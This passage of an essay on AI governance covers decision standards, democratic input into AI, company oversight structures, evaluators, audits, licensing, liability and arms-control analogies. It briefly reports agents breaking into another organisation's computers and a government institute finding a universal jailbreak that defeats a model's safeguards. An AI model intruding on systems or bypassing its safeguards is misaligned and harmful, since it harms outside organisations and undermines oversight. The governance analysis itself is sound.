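| Safe | It exposes nobody to a serious risk that a careful person would have avoided on the evidence at the time | The council never tests how often the software stops payments to honest claimants |
| Inclusive | The people it significantly affects, or their representatives, can influence it before it is final | The council hears from claimants only after it signs the contract |
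| Legitimate | Whoever makes it has the right to do so and follows fair rules | An official signs without the authority to commit the city |
| Adaptive | People can change or reverse it when circumstances change | The contract lasts ten years and has no exit clause |

A decision's effectiveness depends on what happens after the council signs, and its safety depends on what the council knew beforehand. If the council skipped the tests, the decision was unsafe, even if by luck no honest claimant lost money.

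*Legitimate* is the hardest word to define because it can mean either accepted or rightful. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes legitimacy as people's acceptance that a process was fair and well considered, even if they dislike the result. Pollsters can measure this acceptance, but it may have been manufactured by rulers. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) imagines a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. It suggests that a person's consent might then count only if they also had a qualified AI adviser. A government with a super-persuader could win acceptance for almost any decision, so legitimacy also has to depend on whether the government had the right to decide.

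Applying the standards is harder when a society disagrees about its goals. Dafoe gives the example of software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that one such program wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Researchers later showed that some such difference is unavoidable unless the program predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

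Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program flags 50 people in group A and 20 in group B as likely to reoffend, and 80% of those it flags in each group do. A flag is therefore equally reliable for both groups. But the program wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who would not reoffend (10 of 50), and only 5% of those in group B (4 of 80). More engineering could reduce the errors, but somebody still has to decide whether it matters more that flags are equally reliable or that both groups have the same rate of wrongful flags.

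### Directions of change

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn try to avoid such disputes by asking how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those are now, instead of describing an ideal society. Someone who gives economic equality a weight of *X* today should give it a new weight, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*), in special circumstances *Y*. They call this a "vector field" approach because it attaches an arrow to each starting position instead of choosing one destination for everybody.

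They group the resulting *desiderata*, or desirable qualities, under four headings. *Efficiency* concerns the total benefit. It includes making rapid progress, having good safety techniques and avoiding chaos. It also includes being able to take drastic steps, such as worldwide surveillance, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe.

*Allocation* concerns who benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share the gains. Economic growth would also make generosity cost less. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output grew 50 to 75 times, or about six doublings, 5% of it could give everyone $40,000 a year. They therefore care more about ensuring that the powerful are not completely selfish than about making them very generous.

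*Population* concerns new digital minds, which people might mistreat without noticing. Giving them the vote would also create a problem for democracy, since one mind could copy itself many times before an election. *Process* concerns how people decide. Decision-makers would need wisdom, technical understanding, the ability to act quickly and a willingness to revise old norms.

Inclusion and legitimacy are missing from the process desiderata, though Dafoe put both in his own definitions of good governance in 2019 and 2022. The list covers only what superintelligence makes more important and does not claim to be complete, so leaving them out does not reject them. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the case for political participation could weaken. People value participation for its own sake and because it brings in information and protects different interests, but a superintelligence might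 gather the information and predict everyone's preferences without asking. This argument seems to overlook that participation also lets people object when those in charge have misunderstood them, and a superintelligence could misunderstand them too.

The approach is also less neutral than it looks. One of its desiderata, continuity, includes preventing wealth and power from changing hands too abruptly. Bostrom and colleagues admit in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, people who started out poor would gain on average. A poor person might therefore want less continuity, so the policy direction someone prefers can depend on their starting position. The LessWrong post *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* adds that the points about allocation and process would probably apply to any technological revolution.

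### Good outcomes and good procedures

Suppose a company trains a model that can design vaccines but could also help someone design a virus. Its executives are competent and care about the public. They consult no one outside the company and give the model only to a few hospitals. Years later it is clear that they were right, because the hospitals have saved many lives with it and nobody has misused it.

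Now suppose a country holds a referendum on whether to let anyone download the same model. The campaign is honest, voters hear from experts, turnout is high and 60% vote yes. A terrorist then uses the model to make a virus that kills thousands of people.

The company decided well if we judge by results but badly if we judge by procedure, and the reverse is true of the voters. The philosopher Seth Lazar separates three questions about power: what people use it for, how they exercise it, and who has it. The executives used their power for a good purpose but can't easily explain why they should have had it. The voters had every right to decide but chose something terrible.

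The executives imposed a risk on people who had no say, which is a problem even though a patient whose life the company saved may see nothing wrong with it. A rule allowing them to do this would also allow other companies to do it. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging such a release, the chance that at least one would get it wrong would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Seger and colleagues cite the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they largely attribute to BP's cost-cutting, as an example of the harm a single company can do.

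Voting can produce better judgements as well as fairer ones, but only under certain conditions. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, studied voters who each judge a question independently. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, but if that chance falls to 45%, the majority is wrong just as often. Real voters often share sources and mistakes, so a large majority on a technical question may be weaker evidence than it looks.

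A fair vote also can't justify every decision. Children and foreigners killed by the virus had no vote, and following the rules doesn't entitle a majority to sacrifice a minority.

Dafoe's list contains standards for both results and procedure but doesn't rank them, so it doesn't settle which decision was better. When people have to choose, they don't yet know the result and can check only the evidence, the rules and who took part. So even someone who thinks only outcomes matter has a practical reason to care about procedure.

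### Where the standards collide

Inclusive decisions take time, and no public meeting could reach one within the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to check a serious security alert. The public could help write the rules for such alerts in advance, though nobody can foresee every emergency. Bostrom and colleagues accept either fast decisions or an ability to slow AI down until slower procedures can keep up. The slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026 could therefore make decisions more inclusive as well as safer.

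Accountability can conflict with secrecy. If a company discovers that its model can break into a widely used banking system, publishing the evidence would help criminals exploit the flaw before the banks repaired it. If the company keeps the evidence secret, outsiders can't tell whether it withheld the model to protect the public or to hide a defect. It could show the evidence to inspectors who promise confidentiality, and publish it after the repair, but until then the public would have to trust the inspectors.

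Caution can also be ineffective. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers published a method for imitating visual styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Somebody reproduced the method and released it within 11 days. In 2023 Meta restricted its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but it leaked about a week later. Both companies gave up some benefits of openness and gained little safety.

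### What "democratising AI" means

Technology companies often say they are democratising AI, by which they usually mean making it easier to access. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that researchers also use the term vaguely. Of the papers it analysed on this theme, 59% did not explain how anything would become more democratic, and 75% did not explain for what purpose.

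Seger and colleagues, who include Dafoe, distinguish four meanings of democratising AI. Democratising *use* means letting more people use AI, as Stability AI did with its image generator. Democratising *development* means helping more people build it, for example by sharing models or computing power. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money it earns. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of their profits in any year when they exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of world economic output. Democratising *governance* means giving more people influence over decisions about the other three.

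These aims can conflict. Software for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find new poisons. If the public wanted access restricted, governing the software democratically would mean letting fewer people use it. Seger and colleagues think democratic governance should take precedence, because wider access is good only if it serves the people it affects. They note that patients everywhere could still benefit if a few licensed laboratories ran the software and shared the medicines.

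This argument is convincing when the public has decided. But a company could also protect its own market by claiming that the public would want restrictions. A company can't call its choice to release or withhold a model democratic until people have said what they want through a fair process.

### Who is entitled to decide

Experts have a claim to a say in decisions about AI because they understand the technology. Bostrom and colleagues worry about leaders who can't follow a technical argument and have to choose between specialists who contradict each other. But an expert who estimates that a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster has no special authority to say whether that risk is acceptable.

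Elected governments have the authority to set such limits and the power to enforce them, and voters can remove them from office. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) want companies to use democratic processes too. They consider government action crucial but insufficient, because companies know more and can act sooner, AI crosses borders, and some politicians want to entrench their own power. A sceptic could answer that a government that regulates badly may lose office, whereas a company that runs a poor public consultation loses very little.

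A third view is that whoever bears the consequences should make the decision. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision burdens outsiders who can't easily avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the expense of consulting them. It can be hard to say who is affected. Longtermists would include people not yet born, whom nobody can consult, and critics such as Cremer and Kemp distrust a small group that claims to speak for future generations.

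An open invitation to a consultation mostly attracts people who already care about AI. Seger and colleagues prefer *representative deliberation*, in which organisers use a lottery to choose a group that reflects the population, and the participants question experts before deciding.

Others would leave decisions to users, who can judge what is good for them. Ovadya and colleagues agree about most everyday choices, but users may harm other people and may find it hard to switch systems. Users are also often not the people most affected. When a bank uses AI to assess loans, the bank is the user, but the decision affects a rejected applicant more.

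The four claims conflict less if each group answers a different question. Users could choose how their chatbots talk to them, experts could estimate the danger of releasing a model, and an elected body or a representative panel could decide how much danger to accept. Somebody would still have to decide which group answers which question, and AI companies now largely decide this for their own products.

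### Experiments in public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with a *constitution*, a list of written principles. An AI grader picks which of two answers to a question better fits a principle, and the model learns from these choices. Before this project, Anthropic's staff had chosen all the principles for its Claude models.

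For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, though not by race. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because participants in pilot tests had been confused. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, to cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules and contribute 1,127 statements of their own.

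After the organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable suggestions, 275 statements remained. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and kept those that scored at least about 0.723. A statement therefore needed roughly 85% support in both groups, or more in one to make up for less in the other.

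This rule protects minorities. Group A was nearly twice the size of group B, so a statement with 95% support in A and 50% in B would have had about 79% support overall but a score of only 0.475. But the rule also removes the most contested questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither reached the constitution. A chatbot still has to answer questions on which those values conflict, so its developer decides how it answers them.

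The researchers trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the two constitutions shared about half their ideas and that the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, especially disability and physical appearance. Both models' answers to opinion polls were closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'.

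Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how faithfully a model followed its constitution, so participants could not verify that it obeyed their rules. Anthropic also admits to many judgement calls, such as when moderators removed a proposal to bar people with criminal records from using AI. Participants could influence how a chatbot behaved, but not who could use it or whether anyone should build it.

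*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers the experiment a promising step towards more democratic alignment, but notes that the model applied the chosen principles even to users who disagreed with them. Laws also apply to people who disagree with them, but citizens can vote for legislators who promise to repeal a law. The participants had no such power over Anthropic.

In 2023 Meta held a forum on generative AI with Stanford University, in which about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States talked in small groups, put questions to experts and gave their opinions before and after the discussions. Most were willing to let chatbots use past conversations to improve their answers if users knew about it. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its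 models should behave. The respondents mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some passages where they did not. Meta and OpenAI each decided what to do with the results.

In a 2024 study published in *Science*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI system called the "Habermas Machine" could help people agree. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on political questions. The AI drafted a statement that the whole group might support, then revised it after they criticised the draft. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. AI mediation could make public deliberation cheaper, but a statement that everyone likes may be vague, and the groups had no power to carry out what they agreed.

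### Whether the public bound anyone

Ovadya and colleagues rate public processes by how much power they take from the organisation that runs them. The table uses their example of rules on how far an AI system may persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Cases they place there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company writes the rules alone | None named |
| 1 | Advises the company | Anthropic's experiment; Meta's forums on AI |
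| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the company rejects them by a method fixed in advance | None named |
| 3 | Writes rules that the company can't veto | None named |
| 4 | Starts automatically in set circumstances, such as before a new model's release, and binds the company | Rulings by Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | None named |

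None of these experiments was binding on the company that ran it. Anthropic's came closest, because it changed a product. The company used one clause from the public's constitution, on disability rights, to train models it released, but it chose the clause itself. Two of Ovadya's co-authors work at Meta and others promote public deliberation for a living, so they had little reason to underrate these efforts.

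The Oversight Board shows that a company can bind itself, since Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts. But the board is unrepresentative, because the public does not choose its members, and it can only give advice on wider policy. Meta also has more representative forums, but their role is only advisory.

Anthropic could have reached level 2 by publishing, before the first vote, how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the scale too quickly, because a company could bind itself to a decision made by people who were badly informed or manipulated. They accept that democratic processes can be slow but think better methods could make them faster.

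A promise to obey the public can also contain a condition that is almost impossible to meet. Facebook (now Meta) once let its users vote on changes to its terms and promised to follow the result if 30% of them took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on changes that included abolishing these votes, and 88% voted against the changes. The 30% threshold was then about 300 million people, so Facebook treated the result as advice and abolished the votes.

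## Institutions within companies and countries

Facebook could abolish its users' votes because nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. To find an institution that can constrain a company, Dafoe suggests in his 2022 chapter that people start with the externality, or effect on outsiders. They should then ask whether a body is fit to deal with it:

- Does its authority cover the right territory and subject?
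- Does it legitimately represent the people affected?
- Does it have the technical knowledge and the organisational ability?
- Can it change people's incentives enough to alter what they do?

Dafoe gives the example of self-driving cars, whose software can endanger other road users. Traffic safety agencies already regulate vehicles, so they are the natural choice to oversee that software. But they would need new skills, such as judging software in a simulator and guarding against hackers taking over a whole fleet. Courts would also have to divide liability between makers and users. Dafoe expects the public to worry too much about whom a car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash, a choice cars will rarely face.

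### One training run

The method is harder to apply to AI development. Suppose a developer in California plans to train a model by letting thousands of copies practise programming and hacking in a Texas data centre. The copies might break into other organisations' computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or a thief might steal the model.

Suppose three more months of security work would cost the developer $2 billion in profit and cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost outsiders $500 billion, the delay is worth $5 billion to them. Society would gain from the delay, but the developer would be worse off unless it expected to pay at least 40% of the damage. These figures are invented, but any developer that keeps the profits and bears little of the harm has the same kind of incentive to skip the extra work.

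| Question | What this training run requires | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Authority over the company and the data centre, and protection for victims anywhere | California can sue the company, but most victims may live elsewhere |
| Subject | Authority over training | Most product regulators act only when a company sells something |
| Political standing | A body that represents the outsiders at risk | The company's board does not answer to them |
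| Technical competence | Staff who can test an unfinished model and the barriers around it | Most such people work for AI companies |
| Institutional competence | The ability to decide within days and keep secrets | Courts take years |
| Influence | The power to stop the run, or to make haste cost more than $2 billion | California's largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation |

No existing body passes every test. The company's board has the access and the power but doesn't represent outsiders. The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU but cannot stop a training run in Texas. A US federal agency that could inspect and halt training would come closest, though people abroad would have no vote over it. Until such an agency exists, the method suggests combining inspectors inside the company, who supply the knowledge, with a public authority that supplies the standing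 and the power.

### Power and politicised issues

The method assumes that people build institutions to solve problems, but the political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that American politicians do not design agencies to be effective. The losers in a fight over a new agency usually keep enough power to bargain over its design, and they use that power to weaken the agency. On this view, an AI regulator's design would reflect the concessions that developers, rival politicians and existing agencies could win from each other, even if someone had analysed the externality clearly.

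Moe's objection is a good reason not to use Dafoe's method to predict which institutions will appear. The method can still reveal what a weak institution lacks, and critics can then ask who benefits from the gap.

Dafoe concedes that the method works badly on deeply politicised issues, where people disagree about the goal. In his example, American conservatives and liberals disagree about what safe and legitimate social media moderation would be, so they can't agree on whether an institution provides it. He expects AI to create more such disputes, because decisions once made in people's heads will move into software that others can inspect and try to control.

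Even useful changes that few people oppose can fail if they require too much institutional adaptation. Dafoe cites the failed plan to make millions of scanned books available in American libraries. The dispute was mainly about books that were out of print but still in copyright, not out of copyright as he says, which is why the plan needed a change in the law or a court settlement.

### Nonprofit control at OpenAI

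In 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a company. The charity's directors had a duty to its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

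The directors lacked influence despite their authority, because the company depended on staff and an investor who could go elsewhere. They also explained very little to employees. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Staff might have reacted differently if the directors had shown them evidence of a dangerous model.

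In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change in court, and they used that power to obtain conditions. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, including halting a model's release, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.

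These conditions let public officials intervene if OpenAI's directors ignore the mission. But attorneys general have little expertise in machine learning, and the committee relies mainly on the company for information. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at first, though Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors who weren't on that board within a year. The committee's power to halt a release might also come too late, because the imagined training run could cause harm before there was anything to release.

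### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust should have five trustees, with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, it holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it elects could try.

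The trust's majority has been less secure in practice than it sounds. The LessWrong writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October the trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant. The board therefore had three trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing later that month gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Under Nasdaq rules, the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

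Her place there matters if Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* is right that the trust needs the committee's consent to appoint or remove the seventh director, and that the founders will probably control the committee. The trust could then freely choose only three of the seven directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders can't check all of its terms.

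The structure protects Anthropic's leaders from investors who want faster profits, but it is much less clear that it protects the public from those leaders' mistakes. The trustees are not publicly known to have reversed any decision about a model. In February 2026, the trust didn't prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, although the trustees may have agreed with the change.

### Evaluators inside the companies

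A board or a trust can use its powers well only if it knows what is happening. *Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company and publish what they find. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to admit them, but by early October their companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of that account.

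Anthropic agreed to more open terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined confidential details, and METR may publicly question those redactions. Newer evaluators have fewer rights, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

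METR has published criticism of Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

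On the same day, METR published a study, begun before the embedding agreement, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing this evidence would help other developers go faster. He may well be right, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the grounds for it. A public authority with a duty of confidentiality could check the evidence for them.

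OpenAI has conceded less. In June its legal and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read internal Slack messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo's six-person team may publish what OpenAI employees say only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

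The choice of evaluator also matters. Anthropic's first evaluator was Accenture, which it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits can avoid such ties if donors support them. METR, for example, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

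Even an independent evaluator with full access has imperfect tools. Researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other settings, and that tests become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Evaluators could supply much of the technical competence that the imagined training run requires, but they can only warn the people who have the authority to stop it.

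### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their national governments, and Anthropic lists both among its outside testers. Both institutes answer to elected governments and can draw on intelligence about criminals and hostile states, which private evaluators usually can't. But neither has a general legal power to make a developer submit a model for testing.

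The British institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows both the value of such tests and the limits of voluntary access. After six hours of expert work, its testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly check the final version of the safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

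The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect.

### Mandatory audits

A law can require audits instead of leaving companies to invite them. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found audit reports from only 18. Many of the others may not have needed one, because the law lets employers judge whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered, which also makes the law hard to enforce.

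Pollution control provides better evidence on how to design audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

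Enron's collapse is a similar warning from finance. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved misleading accounts, and Enron went bankrupt the next year. Congress then banned auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many other services and created a board to inspect auditors.

Legislators could copy these rules for AI by charging developers a levy and having a public body assign the auditors. The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified auditors, since choosing at random among three or four organisations provides little independence if all of them hope to work with the same companies again. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

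### Licensing

Licensing prevents anyone from starting a dangerous activity until an authority is satisfied that it is safe. It suits the imagined training run well, because a licence could set conditions before training began. *Advanced AI Governance* lists licensing regimes among proposals for new laws and institutions. China comes closest to having such a regime. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover the training run.

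Aviation shows what licensing can achieve. Regulators certify aircraft designs, airlines and pilots before anyone may carry passengers. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the risk of death per boarding on commercial flights worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and accident investigations also contributed to the decline.

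The Boeing 737 MAX shows how licensing can fail. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees, who knew the aircraft best. Boeing misled the regulator about a flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes, killing 346 people. Dafoe cites the aircraft as an example of commercial pressure leading to excessive risk. An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies it licensed, because there is no agreed way to show that a highly capable model is safe. Licensing could also protect large developers from competition if smaller ones couldn't afford to apply.

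### Liability

Liability lets a developer go ahead but makes it pay for the harm it causes. It is attractive where regulators know little, because the developer can choose the cheapest precautions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed, and treated the company's chatbot app as a product for some of her claims. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no appeal ruling for other courts to follow. In the EU, a revised product liability directive makes clear that software is a product. For products sold from 9 December 2026, victims will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

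Liability works worst for the largest disasters. Reuters puts Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. If the company caused $15 trillion of damage, a court that took everything the company owned would recover only a tenth of the loss. Compulsory insurance could raise that share, but no insurer could cover the whole loss. If a criminal used a model to cause the damage, victims might also be unable to prove which company's model it was.

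Holding a manufacturer liable can make its customers less careful. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok (2012) found that these aircraft then had fewer accidents, and suggested that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer rely on suing the manufacturer. This is a reason to leave some responsibility with companies that use AI. It applies little to harm from a pathogen or a cyberattack, because the victims could have done almost nothing to protect themselves.

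### Whistleblower protection

Auditors, regulators and courts need information that employees often have first. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs or had their duties changed. Fraud cases are only a rough guide to AI, where an employee may have to report a danger before anyone has broken a law.

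SB 53 partly deals with this by protecting employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has not broken the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection against retaliation since August 2026.

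In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators, so an employee who warns one may have no protection under the statute.

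## Institutions between countries

A US agency with the right powers could halt a training run in Texas, because a company that defied it would face American courts and police. Nobody has that kind of authority over the United States or China. Political scientists call this *anarchy*, meaning that no body above states can make and enforce laws. Dafoe considers competition between great powers under anarchy among the hardest problems for AI governance.

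Anarchy produces a *security dilemma*, in which each state alarms the others by arming to protect itself. Suppose the United States builds an AI system to find weaknesses in its own power grid. The same system could find weaknesses in China's grid, and Chinese officials couldn't tell from outside which use the Americans intended. They would have a reason to build a similar system, even if neither government wanted a contest.

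### The price of being inspected

Rival states seldom agree not to arm and to let each other check compliance, even though doing so could save money and reduce danger. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Their model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a secret weapons programme costs a state 1 unit and has a 10% chance of success. Success would be worth 100, so cheating gains the state 9 on average. The agreement is worth 20 to the state, which loses that if the programme succeeds or if its rival detects the programme first. If spies and satellites have a 20% chance of detecting an unfinished programme, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 5.6. This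 is less than the gain, so the state cheats. Inspectors would have to raise the chance of detection to about 39% to deter it. But if the access they needed would also let the rival win a war with few losses, the state would do better to keep them out. The calculation ignores the slightly lower value the model gives to later payoffs.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had little to hide but feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful agreement covered only large warships, because spies could check on shipyards without any country letting in inspectors. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own.

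The trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets looks severe for AI. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images, but those images can't show what a data centre is computing. An inspector who examined a military model closely might also be able to steal it, and the copy would work as well as the original.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Proposals for international control of AI often start from the history of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied that history and listed ways the comparison misleads. Dafoe's 2022 chapter summarises their list as six differences.

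| Difference | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Dangerous uses are easier to separate from peaceful ones | The same model can repair software or attack it |
| Value | Civilian benefits are limited | Civilian benefits are far greater, so restraint costs more |
| Diffusion | Few countries have the materials and skills | Skills and equipment are spread more widely |
| Discernibility of risks | Most people understand what a bomb does | Some dangers sound theoretical or fantastic |
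| Verification and control | Outsiders can observe tests and missiles, and states can control fuel and centrifuges | Cyber-weapons are hard to observe, and chips have many ordinary uses |
| Strategic gradient | Extra warheads add little once a state can strike back after an attack | Each improvement may keep adding power |

Knowledge of AI has spread widely, but two countries own most of the equipment for training the largest models. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

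The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be the strategic gradient, or how much each gain in capability adds to a country's security. Dafoe notes that China kept fewer than 300 warheads for nearly six decades because a 300th would have added little to its security. China has since built hundreds more, but nuclear states can still agree on a ceiling without giving up their ability to retaliate. Nobody has identified a comparable level of AI capability beyond which further gains would stop being useful to an army.

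Zaidi and Dafoe's original list also included the role of private companies. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, so they could have offered them in a negotiation, but a government that signed an AI treaty would first have to control its own companies.

### The plans of 1946

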